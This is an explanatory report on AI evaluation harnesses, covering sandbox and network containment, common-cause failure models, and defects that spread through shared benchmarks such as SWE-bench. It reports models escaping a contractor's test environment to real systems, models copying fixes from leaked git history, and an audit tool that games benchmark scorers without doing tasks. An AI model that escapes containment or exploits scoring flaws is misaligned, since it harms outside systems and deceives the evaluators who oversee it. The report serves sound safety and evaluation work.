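# Shared evaluation harnesses as a common point of failure for AI developers

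## What an evaluation harness is and how it contains a model

An evaluation harness is the software, environment, tools, monitoring and procedures that an AI developer uses to run, confine and score a model in a test. The simplest tests need little of this, because the model only answers a list of questions in text, and a program or a second model marks the answers. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) introduces international guidance that covers tests of this kind but not tests of agents.

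An agent is a model with tools. It can run commands, write programs, open files and sometimes use a network, and it works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. A harness for agents therefore has to contain the agent as well as measure its performance. Containment is the set of safeguards that keep the agent from acting on anything outside the test. Developers share much of this equipment, so a single fault can affect several of them. In 2026, a fault in one contractor's test environment let models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reach real systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is Anthropic's account of its part.

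The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. It defines an AI testing harness as the controls, tooling, monitoring, workflows and supporting infrastructure that testers use to "manage, constrain, observe and evaluate" a model or agent. The definition deliberately covers procedures as well as programs, so a missing shutdown plan is as much a defect of the harness as a bug in its code.

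The word also has a second meaning. Four months earlier, in a July update on cyber security, ASD (2026) had itself used "AI model harness" for the software that surrounds a working agent and plans tasks, calls tools, checks outputs and coordinates several models. Microsoft's MDASH, which directs more than 100 specialised agents to search for software vulnerabilities, is a harness in that sense. A single test can involve both kinds, with the agent's harness running inside the evaluation harness. Here "harness" alone always means the evaluation harness.

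### What happens during a test

Three publicly documented systems show the usual sequence. Inspect is an open-source framework that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released in May 2024. AISI also maintains a collection of more than 200 ready-made evaluations for it. Hawk is a platform that METR, a non-profit evaluator, built around Inspect. Harbor comes from the team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

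A test begins when the framework loads a task. In Harbor, a task is a folder, and Harbor's *Task Structure* lists its contents: an instruction in plain text, a configuration file with settings such as time limits and memory, a description of the machine the agent will work on, and a script that checks the agent's finished work. The folder can also include a worked solution, which a scripted agent runs to confirm that the task is solvable.

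Next the framework starts the machine, usually a container, which is an isolated group of processes that behaves like a separate computer but shares the core of the real computer's operating system. The framework creates the container from a container image, a packaged copy of an operating environment that it can use to start any number of identical containers. Inspect starts a separate container for each test item so that one attempt cannot interfere with another.

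The model runs outside the container, on its provider's servers, and produces text. When that text includes a request to run a command, the framework runs the command in the container and returns the output to the model, which uses it to generate the next step. This loop continues until the model finishes or runs out of time.

The framework keeps a log throughout each attempt. Engineers at Anthropic call the full record of an attempt a transcript and distinguish it from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. For example, if an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Harbor scores outcomes with the task's script, which writes a number to a file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure.

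Testers rarely run just one attempt. Harbor groups attempts into jobs and runs them in parallel, and an example command in its documentation runs 32 at a time on rented cloud machines. A wrong setting in a job's configuration applies to every attempt in that job, and no one is watching each one.

### The layers of containment

*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (AISI, 2025) classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the model can call, whether it can break out to the host computer, and what it can reach over a network. The restrictions testers want along these axes are implemented in different parts of the harness, and different people often maintain them.

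The first separation is between the framework and the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's commands run. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. METR's Hawk uses the same separation. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* treats the program that runs the test and calls the model as trusted and the sandbox as untrusted, and the sandbox never holds the credentials for the model. However, the sandbox isolates only the code that runs inside it. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the Inspect documentation, custom tools and scoring programs run with the framework unless their authors explicitly send the work into the sandbox. A tool that fetches web pages can therefore reach the internet even when the sandbox has no network access. Web search that a model provider runs on its own servers has the same effect, and METR advises users to treat enabling it as granting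 network access.

The container image determines which programs and files the agent finds when it starts, including any password that someone left behind. Images are usually identified by a name and a version tag, and a publisher can move the tag to a newer image at any time. AISI's default image works this way. Testers who want exactly the same image each time must refer to it by its digest, a fingerprint of its contents, and update the digest themselves to receive security fixes.

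A task includes the agent's instructions, which may state what the agent may and may not attack. Such instructions are a weak form of containment, and ASD cautions against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. In many harnesses the task also carries its own network settings, so its author can affect containment in ways the person running the test may not notice. METR's *Isolation Levels* explains that in Hawk, the task's settings determine what its sandbox can reach at the "standard" level, while the person who configures the run decides this at "strict". At "strict", a task that requests internet access without permission fails with an error before it starts.

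Agents often need software that the image lacks. Testers can install it in the image beforehand, or they can let the sandbox contact a package source such as PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. Contacting the registry is convenient, but a public registry also accepts uploads, which METR says a simple list of permitted sites does not prevent. Many Hawk installations therefore add a filter that allows only the types of request meant for reading data, though METR notes that even those can carry some information out.

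When most people call a test "sealed", they are thinking of its network rules. Outbound network control is the general term for a rule or device that decides which outside addresses a test machine can reach. Harbor's *Network Policy* offers full access, no access, or access to a list of named hosts, and a task can use different rules for different phases. This is useful because some agent programs run inside the container and must contact the model's provider, and because a scoring script may need to download software that the agent should not have. Not every cloud service can enforce every rule, so Harbor rejects an attempt if the chosen service lacks the necessary feature, rather than running it with weaker protection without the tester's knowledge.

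The containers run on a computer called the host. An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, and code that takes over the kernel controls the whole machine. Hardened alternatives separate the agent from the host's kernel with either a substitute kernel that handles the agent's requests or a small virtual machine that has its own kernel. None of the hardened options in Hawk can give the agent access to a graphics processor, so a test that needs one runs in an ordinary container. Inspect checks that the container software is recent enough to have the features Inspect needs, but AISI leaves security updates to the user.

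The last layer is the operator, meaning the people who authorise, configure, watch and stop a test. METR's reason for this layer is that isolation limits where an agent can go but not how it behaves there. For high-risk tests, METR recommends that a person review the agent's actions live and have the power to end the run. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You just don't test without monitoring."

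### Containment flaws and scoring flaws

A harness can fail at either of its jobs. A containment flaw is a defect or wrong setting that leaves a way out of the test environment. AISI's documentation for Inspect describes an example. If a task's author supplies no network configuration, Inspect generates one that switches the network off. A custom configuration, even one that only sets a memory limit, replaces the generated one entirely, and the underlying container software connects machines to the internet by default. The author has to add one line to keep the machine offline. If the author misses this instruction, the test still works but runs on a machine connected to the internet.

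A scoring flaw makes a test give a wrong result, whether or not the model stays contained. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts a case from Anthropic engineer Buleandra in which no model escaped containment. A newer model appeared to outperform an older one on a test with database queries, partly because it tended to limit the number of rows it requested, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

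People argue over scores, compare them and rerun the tests, so they have some chance of noticing a scoring flaw in the ordinary course of work. A containment flaw is easier to miss because the score can still be correct. An escape can also harm people who have never heard of the test, whereas a wrong score misleads those who rely on it.

A single network setting can compromise both security and measurement. An agent with unintended internet access might look up the answer to its task, which spoils the measurement even if the agent touches nothing else. Harbor gives security and the prevention of "reward hacking" (earning the score without doing the task) as reasons for restricting network access.

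### Capture-the-flag tests and lowered safeguards

Containment matters most in tests of hacking ability, which are commonly capture-the-flag tests. The model receives a fictional scenario and is told that a piece of secret text, the flag, is on another machine on the network. It has to break into that machine and retrieve the text, and Anthropic doesn't prescribe a method. These tests are easy to score automatically because the model either produces the right text or does not. Anthropic began running them in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 challenges, and has since added benchmarks that measure whether a model can find previously unknown vulnerabilities.

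The agent's task in these tests is to attack. An agent that searches widely for a way in is doing the task well, and it need not change its technique if the machine it finds is real. Test designers also add realistic company names, documents and systems, because a crude imitation would be a poor measure of performance against real targets. Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, a realistic-looking target gives a model no clear evidence that it has left the simulation.

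Developers usually switch off some protections for these tests. Publicly released models come with monitoring and with classifiers, which are programs that detect and block misuse. If these stayed on, a model might score low only because a classifier had blocked it. Anthropic runs the tests without them to learn what the underlying model can do, partly so that it can decide which protections the model needs. It sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety training. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI also disabled some of the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to test their maximum capability.

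The reasoning is sound, but it makes safety depend entirely on the harness. Anthropic concedes that testing this way is safe only with adequate containment. Testers also have to decide how strong to make the containment before they know how capable the model is, which is what the test is meant to measure.

### Whether to allow internet access

Testers disagree about whether an agent under test should have internet access. The argument for access is that it makes tests more realistic. Agents in ordinary use look things up, download software and use live services, and testers cannot easily predict which of these a long task will require. A model that fails a task offline might have managed it with a search engine, so an offline test could understate the danger. AISI built its own sandboxing tools partly because existing ones were too restrictive, for example by running Python code safely but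 keeping the agent offline. Pinsent Masons reports that AISI has also given agents internet access as a "deliberate part" of a cyber test.

METR's sandboxes, by contrast, have no internet access unless someone grants it. METR requires this for cyber-related evaluations unless the terms of the test explicitly include outside systems. Most of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests are also meant to run offline, though the company has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk. IT Brief UK reported in 2026 that AISI was tightening how it grants access, adding real-time monitoring, and reviewing its designs so that containment does not depend on how a model behaves.

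For capture-the-flag tests, the cautious side has the stronger argument. The flag is on a machine inside the exercise, so the agent can in principle succeed without leaving it, and testers can supply most reference material and software in the image. This approach loses some information about how a model would combine its skills with live resources, but the loss falls on the testers, who can run a narrower, closely watched test to recover it. A list of permitted hosts is a reasonable compromise when a task needs one, provided that testers have considered what the agent can send to each host as well as what it can retrieve.

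### Why developers hire evaluation contractors

Building all this takes a lot of work. AISI says every serious evaluation team develops much of the supporting infrastructure from scratch and rarely documents it. Many developers therefore use evaluation contractors, outside firms that build or run tests for them. Anthropic says it uses contractors because they offer a more varied set of environments and scenarios than it could build alone, and because they assess its models independently. Both are good reasons, since a developer that writes all its own tests will tend to test for what it already expects and has a commercial interest in the results.

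Hiring a contractor also divides the layers of containment between two organisations. The developer may write the prompt and decide which safeguards to remove, while the contractor prepares the images and sets the network rules. Each depends on settings the other controls. A contractor with several customers may also give them all the same settings.

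## When several failures count as one

Suppose a contractor gives four developers the same wrong network setting, and at each company a model under test then reaches a computer outside the test. Anyone who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know whether the four incidents were separate failures or one failure that happened in four places. Reliability engineers, who study how and how often equipment fails, have worked on this problem for about half a century, mostly in nuclear power.

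### Common mode and common cause

A common-mode failure happens when several systems fail in the same way because of one shared cause. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2022 safety glossary defines it as a special case of common-cause failure, which happens when a single event or cause makes two or more systems fail, whether or not they fail in the same way. If a contractor's faulty update connects one customer's test machines to the internet and gives another customer wrong scores, the two failures have a common cause but different modes. If the update connects both customers' machines to the internet, the failure is common-mode.

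Engineers don't all use the words this way. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, says the term "means different things to different people". The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, has two conflicting definitions in its online vocabulary, Electropedia. The 2014 entry, *common mode failure*, is from the nuclear section and matches the IAEA's definition. The 2024 entry, *common mode failures*, requires only that different items fail in the same mode, and adds that the causes can differ. Under that looser definition, two models that reached the internet through unrelated faults would count as a common-mode failure, so it doesn't help someone determine whether shared equipment was responsible. The stricter nuclear definition applies from here on.

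The IAEA counts a component as failed once it can no longer do its job, whether or not anyone needs it at that moment. A backup generator with an empty tank has failed even if the mains power is on. By the same reasoning, a harness with a containment flaw has failed before any model leaves it. A breach, in which a model acts on something outside the test, is a possible consequence of that failure.

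Most definitions also require the failures to happen close together in time. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* gives the example of a room that becomes humid, which makes every gas detector in it more likely to fail, though the failures may be far apart in time. Rausand and Lundteigen proposed in 2007 that failures of safety equipment belong together if they fall within the same interval between inspections. This rule suits evaluation harnesses well because a wrong setting can go unnoticed for months and lead to breaches at different developers weeks apart. Those breaches belong together if nobody checked and corrected the setting in between.

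Engineers worry about common causes mainly because they defeat redundancy, as when one fault stops both a pump and its backup. AI developers, however, are not backups for one another. The nearest parallel is a fault that affects several reactors at once, which the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency studied in a report on "multi-unit" events (NEA 2022). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has also revised its guidance on common-cause failures across reactor units. The definition therefore carries over to separate developers, but formulas for the failure of a redundant system need some adjustment.

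### Cascades, coincidences and similar mistakes

In a cascading failure, one failure causes the next. Rausand describes items that fail in turn because each failure shifts its load onto its neighbours. For example, a model that escapes from one developer's test might overload a public package registry, which might then stop a second developer's tests that need the registry. A storage tank standard in IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure* excludes failures that are consequences of one another. The IAEA's examples of a common cause, however, include an unintended cascading effect from another failure in the plant. Excluding cascades is more useful here because a common-mode failure calls for repairing the shared component, while a cascade calls for barriers between developers' systems.

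Coincidence is the easiest neighbour to define. If E₁ and E₂ are the events that two systems have failed, the failures are independent when

Pr(E₁ and E₂) = Pr(E₁) × Pr(E₂).

If two systems fail independently, learning that one has failed doesn't change the probability that the other has. If their failures have a common cause, the probability that both fail is higher than the product of their individual probabilities. Investigators can't tell which is the case from two incidents in the same month, because independent failures sometimes coincide, so they have to find out how each one happened.

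Failures with a common cause are hardest to distinguish from failures with similar causes. Two teams that have never met can make the same mistake in a network configuration. If "bad network settings" counts as a cause, then a large share of containment failures have the same cause, and the idea of a common cause loses its meaning. Rausand avoids this by splitting the shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several items failed. Typical coupling factors are the same software, installation staff, procedures or location. If two teams each write their own faulty configuration, their failures have similar root causes but may have no coupling factor.

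### The beta-factor model

Redundancy is much less effective when components can fail from a shared cause. In a university lecture, Zio (2025) gives the example of components that each fail with probability 0.2. If they fail independently and the system needs only one of them, 15 components bring the probability of total failure below one in ten billion. But if all 15 draw on one power supply that has a one in 100,000 chance of failing, the probability of total failure can't fall below that, however many components the designer adds.

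The most common way to put a number on this is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides the failure rate λ of a single component into an independent part and a part due to a common cause:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Here β is the fraction of the component's failures that come from the common cause, or equivalently the probability that a given failure came from it.

Take two pressure sensors, either of which can trigger a shutdown. They could fail separately, or a blockage in the pipe they share could disable both. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give the average probability that such a pair is out of action when the plant needs it:

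[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

τ is the time between inspections, and λ includes only failures that stay hidden until an inspection finds them. The term before the plus sign covers independent failures of both sensors, and the term after it covers failures from a common cause.

Suppose λτ is 0.02, so that each sensor has roughly a 2% chance of failing between inspections. If β is zero, the average probability that both sensors are out of action is about 0.00013. If β is 0.1, the independent part is about 0.00011 and the common-cause part is 0.001, for a total of about 0.0011, more than eight times as high. The common cause produces only one in ten sensor failures but accounts for nine tenths of the remaining risk. A single sensor would be out of action with probability 0.01, so adding a second cuts the risk by a factor of 75 in the ideal case and about nine in the realistic one.

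A β of 0.1 is at the top of the usual range. The 37-question checklist in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives values from 1% to 10% for sensors and from 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that process their signals. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores behind these values seem arbitrary. β can also be estimated from expert judgement or from records of real failures. Common-cause failures are rare, so nuclear operators in several countries have pooled their records since the 1990s. AI evaluation is too young to have such a record, so any value of β for evaluation harnesses would be a guess.

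The model also has a structural weakness, because it assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group, when in practice it often disables only some. This matters for harnesses because a containment flaw can be present at every developer but lead to a breach at only a few.

### Four questions to ask about a set of failures

The definitions above lead to a test for any group of similar-looking incidents, such as several in which a model reached a system outside its evaluation.

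1. Was the component the same?
2. Was the defect the same?
3. Would one repair have prevented all the failures?
4. Did each failure need a further condition, such as the model's own conduct?

If the answers about the component, the defect and the repair are all yes, the incidents are a common-mode failure. The answer about a further condition doesn't change that classification, but it helps explain why some developers with the flaw suffered a breach and others did not.

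Separate copies can count as the same component. A hundred test machines that start from one container image all inherit any flaw in that image. Likewise, if a contractor copies one settings file to each customer, every customer gets the file's flaws. Two network filters from different makers are different components even if they do the same job.

A shared component is little evidence that two failures are really one unless the defect was in that component. If two developers both use the Inspect framework, but one leaves a password in a container image and the other misconfigures a firewall, the framework had nothing to do with either incident.

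The question about repair should be read narrowly. The IAEA uses "repair" for a correction to the direct cause, the particular weakness that let the failure happen, and "remedy" for a correction to the root cause, which includes the reasons why nobody found the weakness. Better training for network engineers is a remedy, and it might have prevented dozens of unrelated incidents that nobody would call one failure. Even in the narrow sense, the repair question alone would count a cascade as one failure, since a repair that prevents the first failure also prevents those that follow from it. The questions about the component and the defect exclude cascades.

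The fourth question is about the step from a flaw to a breach. A flaw leaves a way out of the test, but whether a model takes it can depend on the task, the model and chance. Rausand notes that some analysts count a common-cause event even when the shared cause makes only one item fail, or none, and he calls this controversial. For harnesses, it is best to count flaws and breaches separately. If four developers run the same flawed image and two suffer breaches, that is one common-mode failure of containment at four developers, with breaches at two. When a breach depended on the model's actions, something like a monitor that stopped the run could also have prevented it, even if nobody had found the flaw.

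Some cases remain difficult. Suppose two developers write custom network configurations for Inspect and both forget the line that keeps the test machine offline. These could count as two failures, because each developer made its own mistake in its own file, a separate component. They could also count as one, because both developers relied on the same framework and a safer default in it would have protected both. Counting them as one seems better if the default is easy to overlook and the framework's maintainers could reasonably change it. But the test does not settle when an inconvenient default becomes a defect, and people can disagree about that.

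### Four developers, with separate environments and with a shared one

An invented example shows what sharing does to the risk. Four developers each run 5,000 tests. Any test environment has a probability of 0.1 of containing a containment flaw. In a flawed environment, each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a breach, independently of the other runs, and in a sound environment no run does. The probability that a flawed environment yields at least one breach in 5,000 runs is

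1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.3935,

or about 0.39. Each developer's overall probability of a breach is therefore 0.1 × 0.3935, or about 0.039, whether or not it shares its environment with the others.

If the developers have separate environments whose flaws are independent, the probability that all four suffer a breach is (0.1 × 0.3935)⁴. If they share one environment, it is flawed for all four or for none, and the probability is 0.1 × 0.3935⁴. This is a thousand times as large because the factor of 0.1 appears once instead of four times.

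| | Four separate environments | One shared environment |
|---|---|---|
| At least one developer suffers a breach | 0.148 | 0.086 |
| At least two do | 0.009 | 0.051 |
| All four do | 0.0000024 | 0.0024 |
| Expected number of developers with a breach | 0.157 | 0.157 |

Sharing an environment does not by itself change the expected number of developers affected, but breaches happen less often and affect more developers at once. This makes a breach of at least one developer less likely and a breach of all of them more likely. If one developer is known to have been breached, the probability that any other given developer has also been breached rises from 0.039 to 0.39 when they share an environment, but stays at 0.039 when their environments are separate.

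The example is a version of the binomial failure rate model, which Vesely proposed in 1977. In this model, a shock strikes a group of components, and each one fails or survives independently of the rest. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that the frequency of shocks is hard to estimate, because someone has to record even the shocks that cause no failures. Flaws in harnesses are hard to count for the same reason. In the example, a flawed environment that only one developer uses produces no breach 61% of the time, and even one that all four use produces none 14% of the time. Estimating the number of flaws from the number of breaches will therefore give too low a figure.

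The example may make sharing look safer than it is, because it assumes that the four models behave independently once the flaw is there. Models from different developers may respond to the same task in much the same way. In the extreme case where either all four leave the test or none does, the probability of a breach at all four is 0.039, about 16 times the figure in the table, though the expected number of breaches is still 0.157. The example also assumes that flaws in separate environments are independent, which researchers on diverse software have found reason to doubt.

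### When a breach everywhere is worse

If the harm from breaches adds up, only the average number of breaches matters, and sharing is neither better nor worse. Someone whose main aim is to avoid even a single breach should prefer the shared environment, where the chance of at least one is 0.086 rather than 0.148. The case against sharing depends on failures that happen together being worse than the same number of failures happening separately.

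A flaw in a shared evaluation environment can interrupt testing at every developer that uses it. A developer that finds a containment flaw should stop its tests until someone has repaired it. If the other three developers have sound environments, they can continue testing and perhaps lend some capacity. If all four depend on the flawed environment, they all have to stop, and each must choose between delaying its next model and releasing it with less testing. The flaw alone causes this disruption, so it affects even developers that suffered no breach.

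Developers also lose a point of comparison. When a model does something strange in one harness, running the same task in another helps show whether the model or the environment is the cause. Comparing harnesses can also expose scoring flaws. If one developer's harness inflates results on a shared benchmark, its scores may stand out from everyone else's, but a flaw in a harness that everyone uses can raise all the scores together, so that none stands out.

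Harm to the public can also grow faster than the number of breaches. Several models might attack systems that depend on one another, or incident responders might be overwhelmed. As a rough illustration, suppose harm grows with the square of the number of developers affected, so that breaches at four developers are 16 times as bad as a breach at one. The expected harm in the example is then about 0.18 units with separate environments and 0.34 with a shared one. Sharing nearly doubles the expected harm, although the average number of developers affected is the same. This result depends heavily on how harm grows. The square is an arbitrary choice, and the harm from many small breaches would probably just add up.

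### Whether a shared harness is better built

The example arguably overstates the risk of sharing, because it gives the shared environment the same 0.1 probability of a flaw as each separate one. Four developers that pool their money can pay for more review than any could alone, and a harness with more users gets more use, which exposes faults. A small team that builds its own containment from scratch may well do it badly. Rausand makes a related criticism of the beta-factor model. Because the model holds the total failure rate constant, reducing common-cause failures seems to increase independent ones, which makes no sense in practice.

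If the shared environment has a flaw with probability 0.02, a fifth of the original figure, the expected number of developers with a breach falls to about 0.031, and the probability of at least one breach falls to 0.017. Both are large improvements. The probability that all four developers suffer a breach also falls, to 0.00048, but this is still 200 times the figure for separate environments of the original quality.

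How much better the shared harness has to be therefore depends on which outcome one wants to avoid. Any improvement lowers the average number of developers affected. If harm grows with the square of that number, the shared harness needs to be about half as likely to contain a flaw, which a well-funded team could plausibly achieve. To make a breach at all four developers as unlikely as with separate environments, the probability of a flaw would have to fall from 0.1 to 0.0001, and it is hard to see how anyone could demonstrate so low a probability for software that changes every few weeks.

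Banks face a similar conflict. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, a study prompted by the 2007–2009 financial crisis, examines banks that spread their investments to lower their own risk of failure. If many banks spread them in similar ways, each bank is less likely to fail, but many are more likely to fail at once. An AI developer that moves to a better harness used by its competitors is in much the same position. It lowers its own risk but has little reason to consider the added chance that everyone fails together.

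## How a defect spreads through frameworks, images and benchmarks

The added risk from shared equipment depends on how much AI developers share, and outsiders can see only part of that. The main public record is the system card, in which a developer reports how it tested a new model. System cards name the benchmarks but rarely describe the machines, container images and network rules used to produce the scores.

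### What developers share

The evidence is clearest for benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the code from before the project's developers fixed the bug, and it passes if its own fix satisfies the project's tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark a standard metric in frontier model releases, though OpenAI now recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro.

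Anthropic and OpenAI share at least three other benchmarks. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) and a second R&D World comparison (2026) collect both companies' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop computer use. The third, ExploitBench, matters more for containment because it is a cybersecurity test. Anthropic lists it in the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI reports a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra.

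| Benchmark | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 489 of the 500 tasks | GPT-5, on 477 of the 500 tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Mythos 5: 88.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 88.8 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Mythos 5: 85.0 | GPT-5.5: 78.7 |
| ExploitBench | Claude Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra: 100 |

The task counts for SWE-bench Verified come from Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, also leaves out 16 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. OpenAI's figures for Terminal-Bench include a score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but that isn't evidence of what Google itself runs.

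Two developers can use the same benchmark with different harnesses. OpenAI reports a score of 88.0 for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Anthropic reports about 81, from a run with an agent program called mini-SWE-agent. On the earlier version 2.0, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in Harbor and OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 in a specialised harness, according to the summary page *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. A defect in the tasks could have affected both companies' scores, but one in Harbor might have affected only Anthropic's.

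Outside evaluators are more open about their frameworks than developers are. Apollo Research announced in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that, after a three-month trial, it would replace its own framework with Inspect, partly to avoid duplicating work. METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, also built Hawk around Inspect. If METR used Hawk for those tests, a defect in Inspect could have affected Anthropic's results even if Anthropic had never installed Inspect.

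According to UK AISI's guide to Inspect, the framework can run Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anyone can therefore test all three companies' agents in one framework. Whether the companies use Inspect in their internal harnesses can only be inferred.

### How one defect reaches many users

Default settings spread widely because most users leave them alone. AISI's ready-made version of SWE-bench, documented in Inspect Evals' *SWE-bench*, keeps the sandbox offline unless the user grants internet access, which protects even users who never consider the question. By default, this version also downloads its container images by name from a public registry that Epoch AI maintains. CoreWeave, a cloud provider, uses the same registry in its guide for customers. A defect in Epoch's images could therefore reach both AISI's users and CoreWeave's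 customers.

AISI pins the task data to one exact version, but the image names end in "latest", a tag that Epoch AI can move to a newer image. The environment the model works in can therefore change between runs even though the questions stay the same.

Images also inherit from one another. Epoch AI describes how SWE-bench's authors build them in three stages:

- a base image with the operating system and common tools
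- an environment image with the software that a group of tasks needs
- a final image with the project's code for one task

Epoch AI built final images for 2,290 of the 2,294 tasks in the full SWE-bench, and a defect in the base image would be in all of them. The 850 tasks from the Django project use 12 environment images, so a defect in one would affect about 71 tasks on average. A defect confined to one final image affects a single task, but one program generates the set-up scripts for all the final images, and a mistake in its template is copied into every script.

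Tasks also move between benchmarks. Harbor's developers have written 54 adapters, programs that convert other benchmarks' tasks into Harbor's format, and now have a pool of 6,627 candidate tasks. If a task's instructions contradict its scoring script, the converted task will have the same contradiction.

Selecting tasks for difficulty can even concentrate such faults. To build a short benchmark from the hardest tasks in this pool, the Terminal-Bench team kept those that strong models reliably fail. Broken tasks easily pass this filter because an unsolvable task looks like a very hard one, so the team follows the filter with an automated audit and a human audit.

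### Why a repair misses older copies

When maintainers repair a defect, copies made afterwards include the repair, but earlier copies keep the defect until someone replaces them. A tester who has pinned an image by its digest will keep getting the defective version. A tester who uses the tag "latest" may also keep getting it, because a computer that already holds an image under that tag will often reuse it without checking for a newer one. Someone who has forked a repository (copied a project's code to develop it separately) has to add the repair to their copy by hand.

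Testers have good reasons to keep old versions. They can compare a new score with last year's only if the test is the same. Epoch AI also points out that rebuilding an image from its source files can give a different result, because SWE-bench's files generally don't specify exact versions of the software they install. Several versions of a benchmark can be in use within months of each other. Developers have recently reported scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1, and The Next Web (2026) describes OpenAI's results on version 4.0.

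Pinning a version protects a tester from new defects but preserves old ones. Following "latest" brings in repairs sooner, but it also exposes many users to any new defect at about the same time. To contain defects, it seems best to pin the version and make someone responsible for checking whether its maintainers have since repaired anything.

A defect can also persist because its fix is switched off. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes a proposed fix to the scoring function of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The fix is disabled by default, so users who installed it without changing the settings would still have the defect. Chen's own copy of τ-bench contains an active repair, so a fork can also be more reliable than the original.

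### The SWE-bench images

The best-documented case of a defect spreading in these ways is in SWE-bench. Its tasks come from software projects that use Git, which stores a project's successive versions. A model should be able to see the history up to the bug report, as a human developer would, but nothing later, because the later history includes the developers' fix. SWE-bench's set-up scripts were meant to hide the later history, but in some images a model could still find it.

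In the post that introduced the registry, Epoch AI's engineer wrote that later history might remain accessible in some images, and that this was unlikely to matter yet but could with future models. He left the history in place because he wanted the images to be identical to those the original scripts produced. That kept scores comparable, but it also put the defect into a second set of images, which AISI's version of the benchmark now downloads by default.

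In 2025, users reported that models were finding the fixes. Members of the SWE-bench team responded in a Hacker News discussion, and one called the problem "a classic bug". The team had believed that its code removed the later history, and it was issuing corrected containers. Its members said the problem had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs, and only with recent models. One reader objected that the team had made only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check old runs, but still thought the estimate was probably right.

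IQuestLab tested its model IQuest-Coder-V1 without the corrected containers. It announced a score of 81.4%, but the outdated images it used still contained the later history. According to AICybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the lab repeated the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%. In a January 2026 Hacker News thread about the case, a SWE-bench maintainer told users to update both the code and the images.

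*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the history. That is about 100 tasks, yet the corrected score is only about 26 tasks lower. The model could apparently solve most of the copied tasks without copying, so the drop in its score understates how often it used the defect.

Others made their own repairs. Epoch AI still uses images built from an old version of SWE-bench, but removes the later history whenever it starts a container. The images themselves still contain that history, so anyone else who runs them needs to remove it too. LogicStar built another set of images without the later history. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, removes the whole history before the agent starts and restores it only for scoring. It used this method to rerun two related benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro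 and SWE-bench Multilingual.

This was a scoring flaw, since the models read files in their own sandboxes and reached nothing outside them. It also met the previous section's test for a common-mode failure, because the images came from the same scripts and had the same defect. If the team had corrected the defect before anyone copied the images, that one correction would have prevented all the wrong scores. After the images were copied, each set of copies needed its own repair.

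The failure also occurred only if a model searched the history and used what it found. Earlier models seldom did, so the defect stayed hidden until models improved. Human reviewers missed it too. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 software developers had checked the tasks, three to each task, but they mainly checked the descriptions and tests, which didn't contain the defect.

### Flaws in single tasks and in the common design

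Three audits from 2026 help show whether most flaws are in individual tasks or in the design that all of a benchmark's tasks share. The broadest is by Wang and colleagues, who built an auditing system called BenchJack. It directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark works, search it for eight classes of flaw, and build a demonstration that earns the highest possible score without doing the tasks. They applied it to ten benchmarks totaling about 8,600 tasks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld. BenchJack reported 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten.

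Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The single-task flaws were numerous but barely changed how much of a benchmark BenchJack could exploit. The decisive flaws were in the design shared by all of a benchmark's tasks. In six of the ten benchmarks, these were poor separation between the agent and the scoring program, a scoring program that trusted output the agent could alter, or both.

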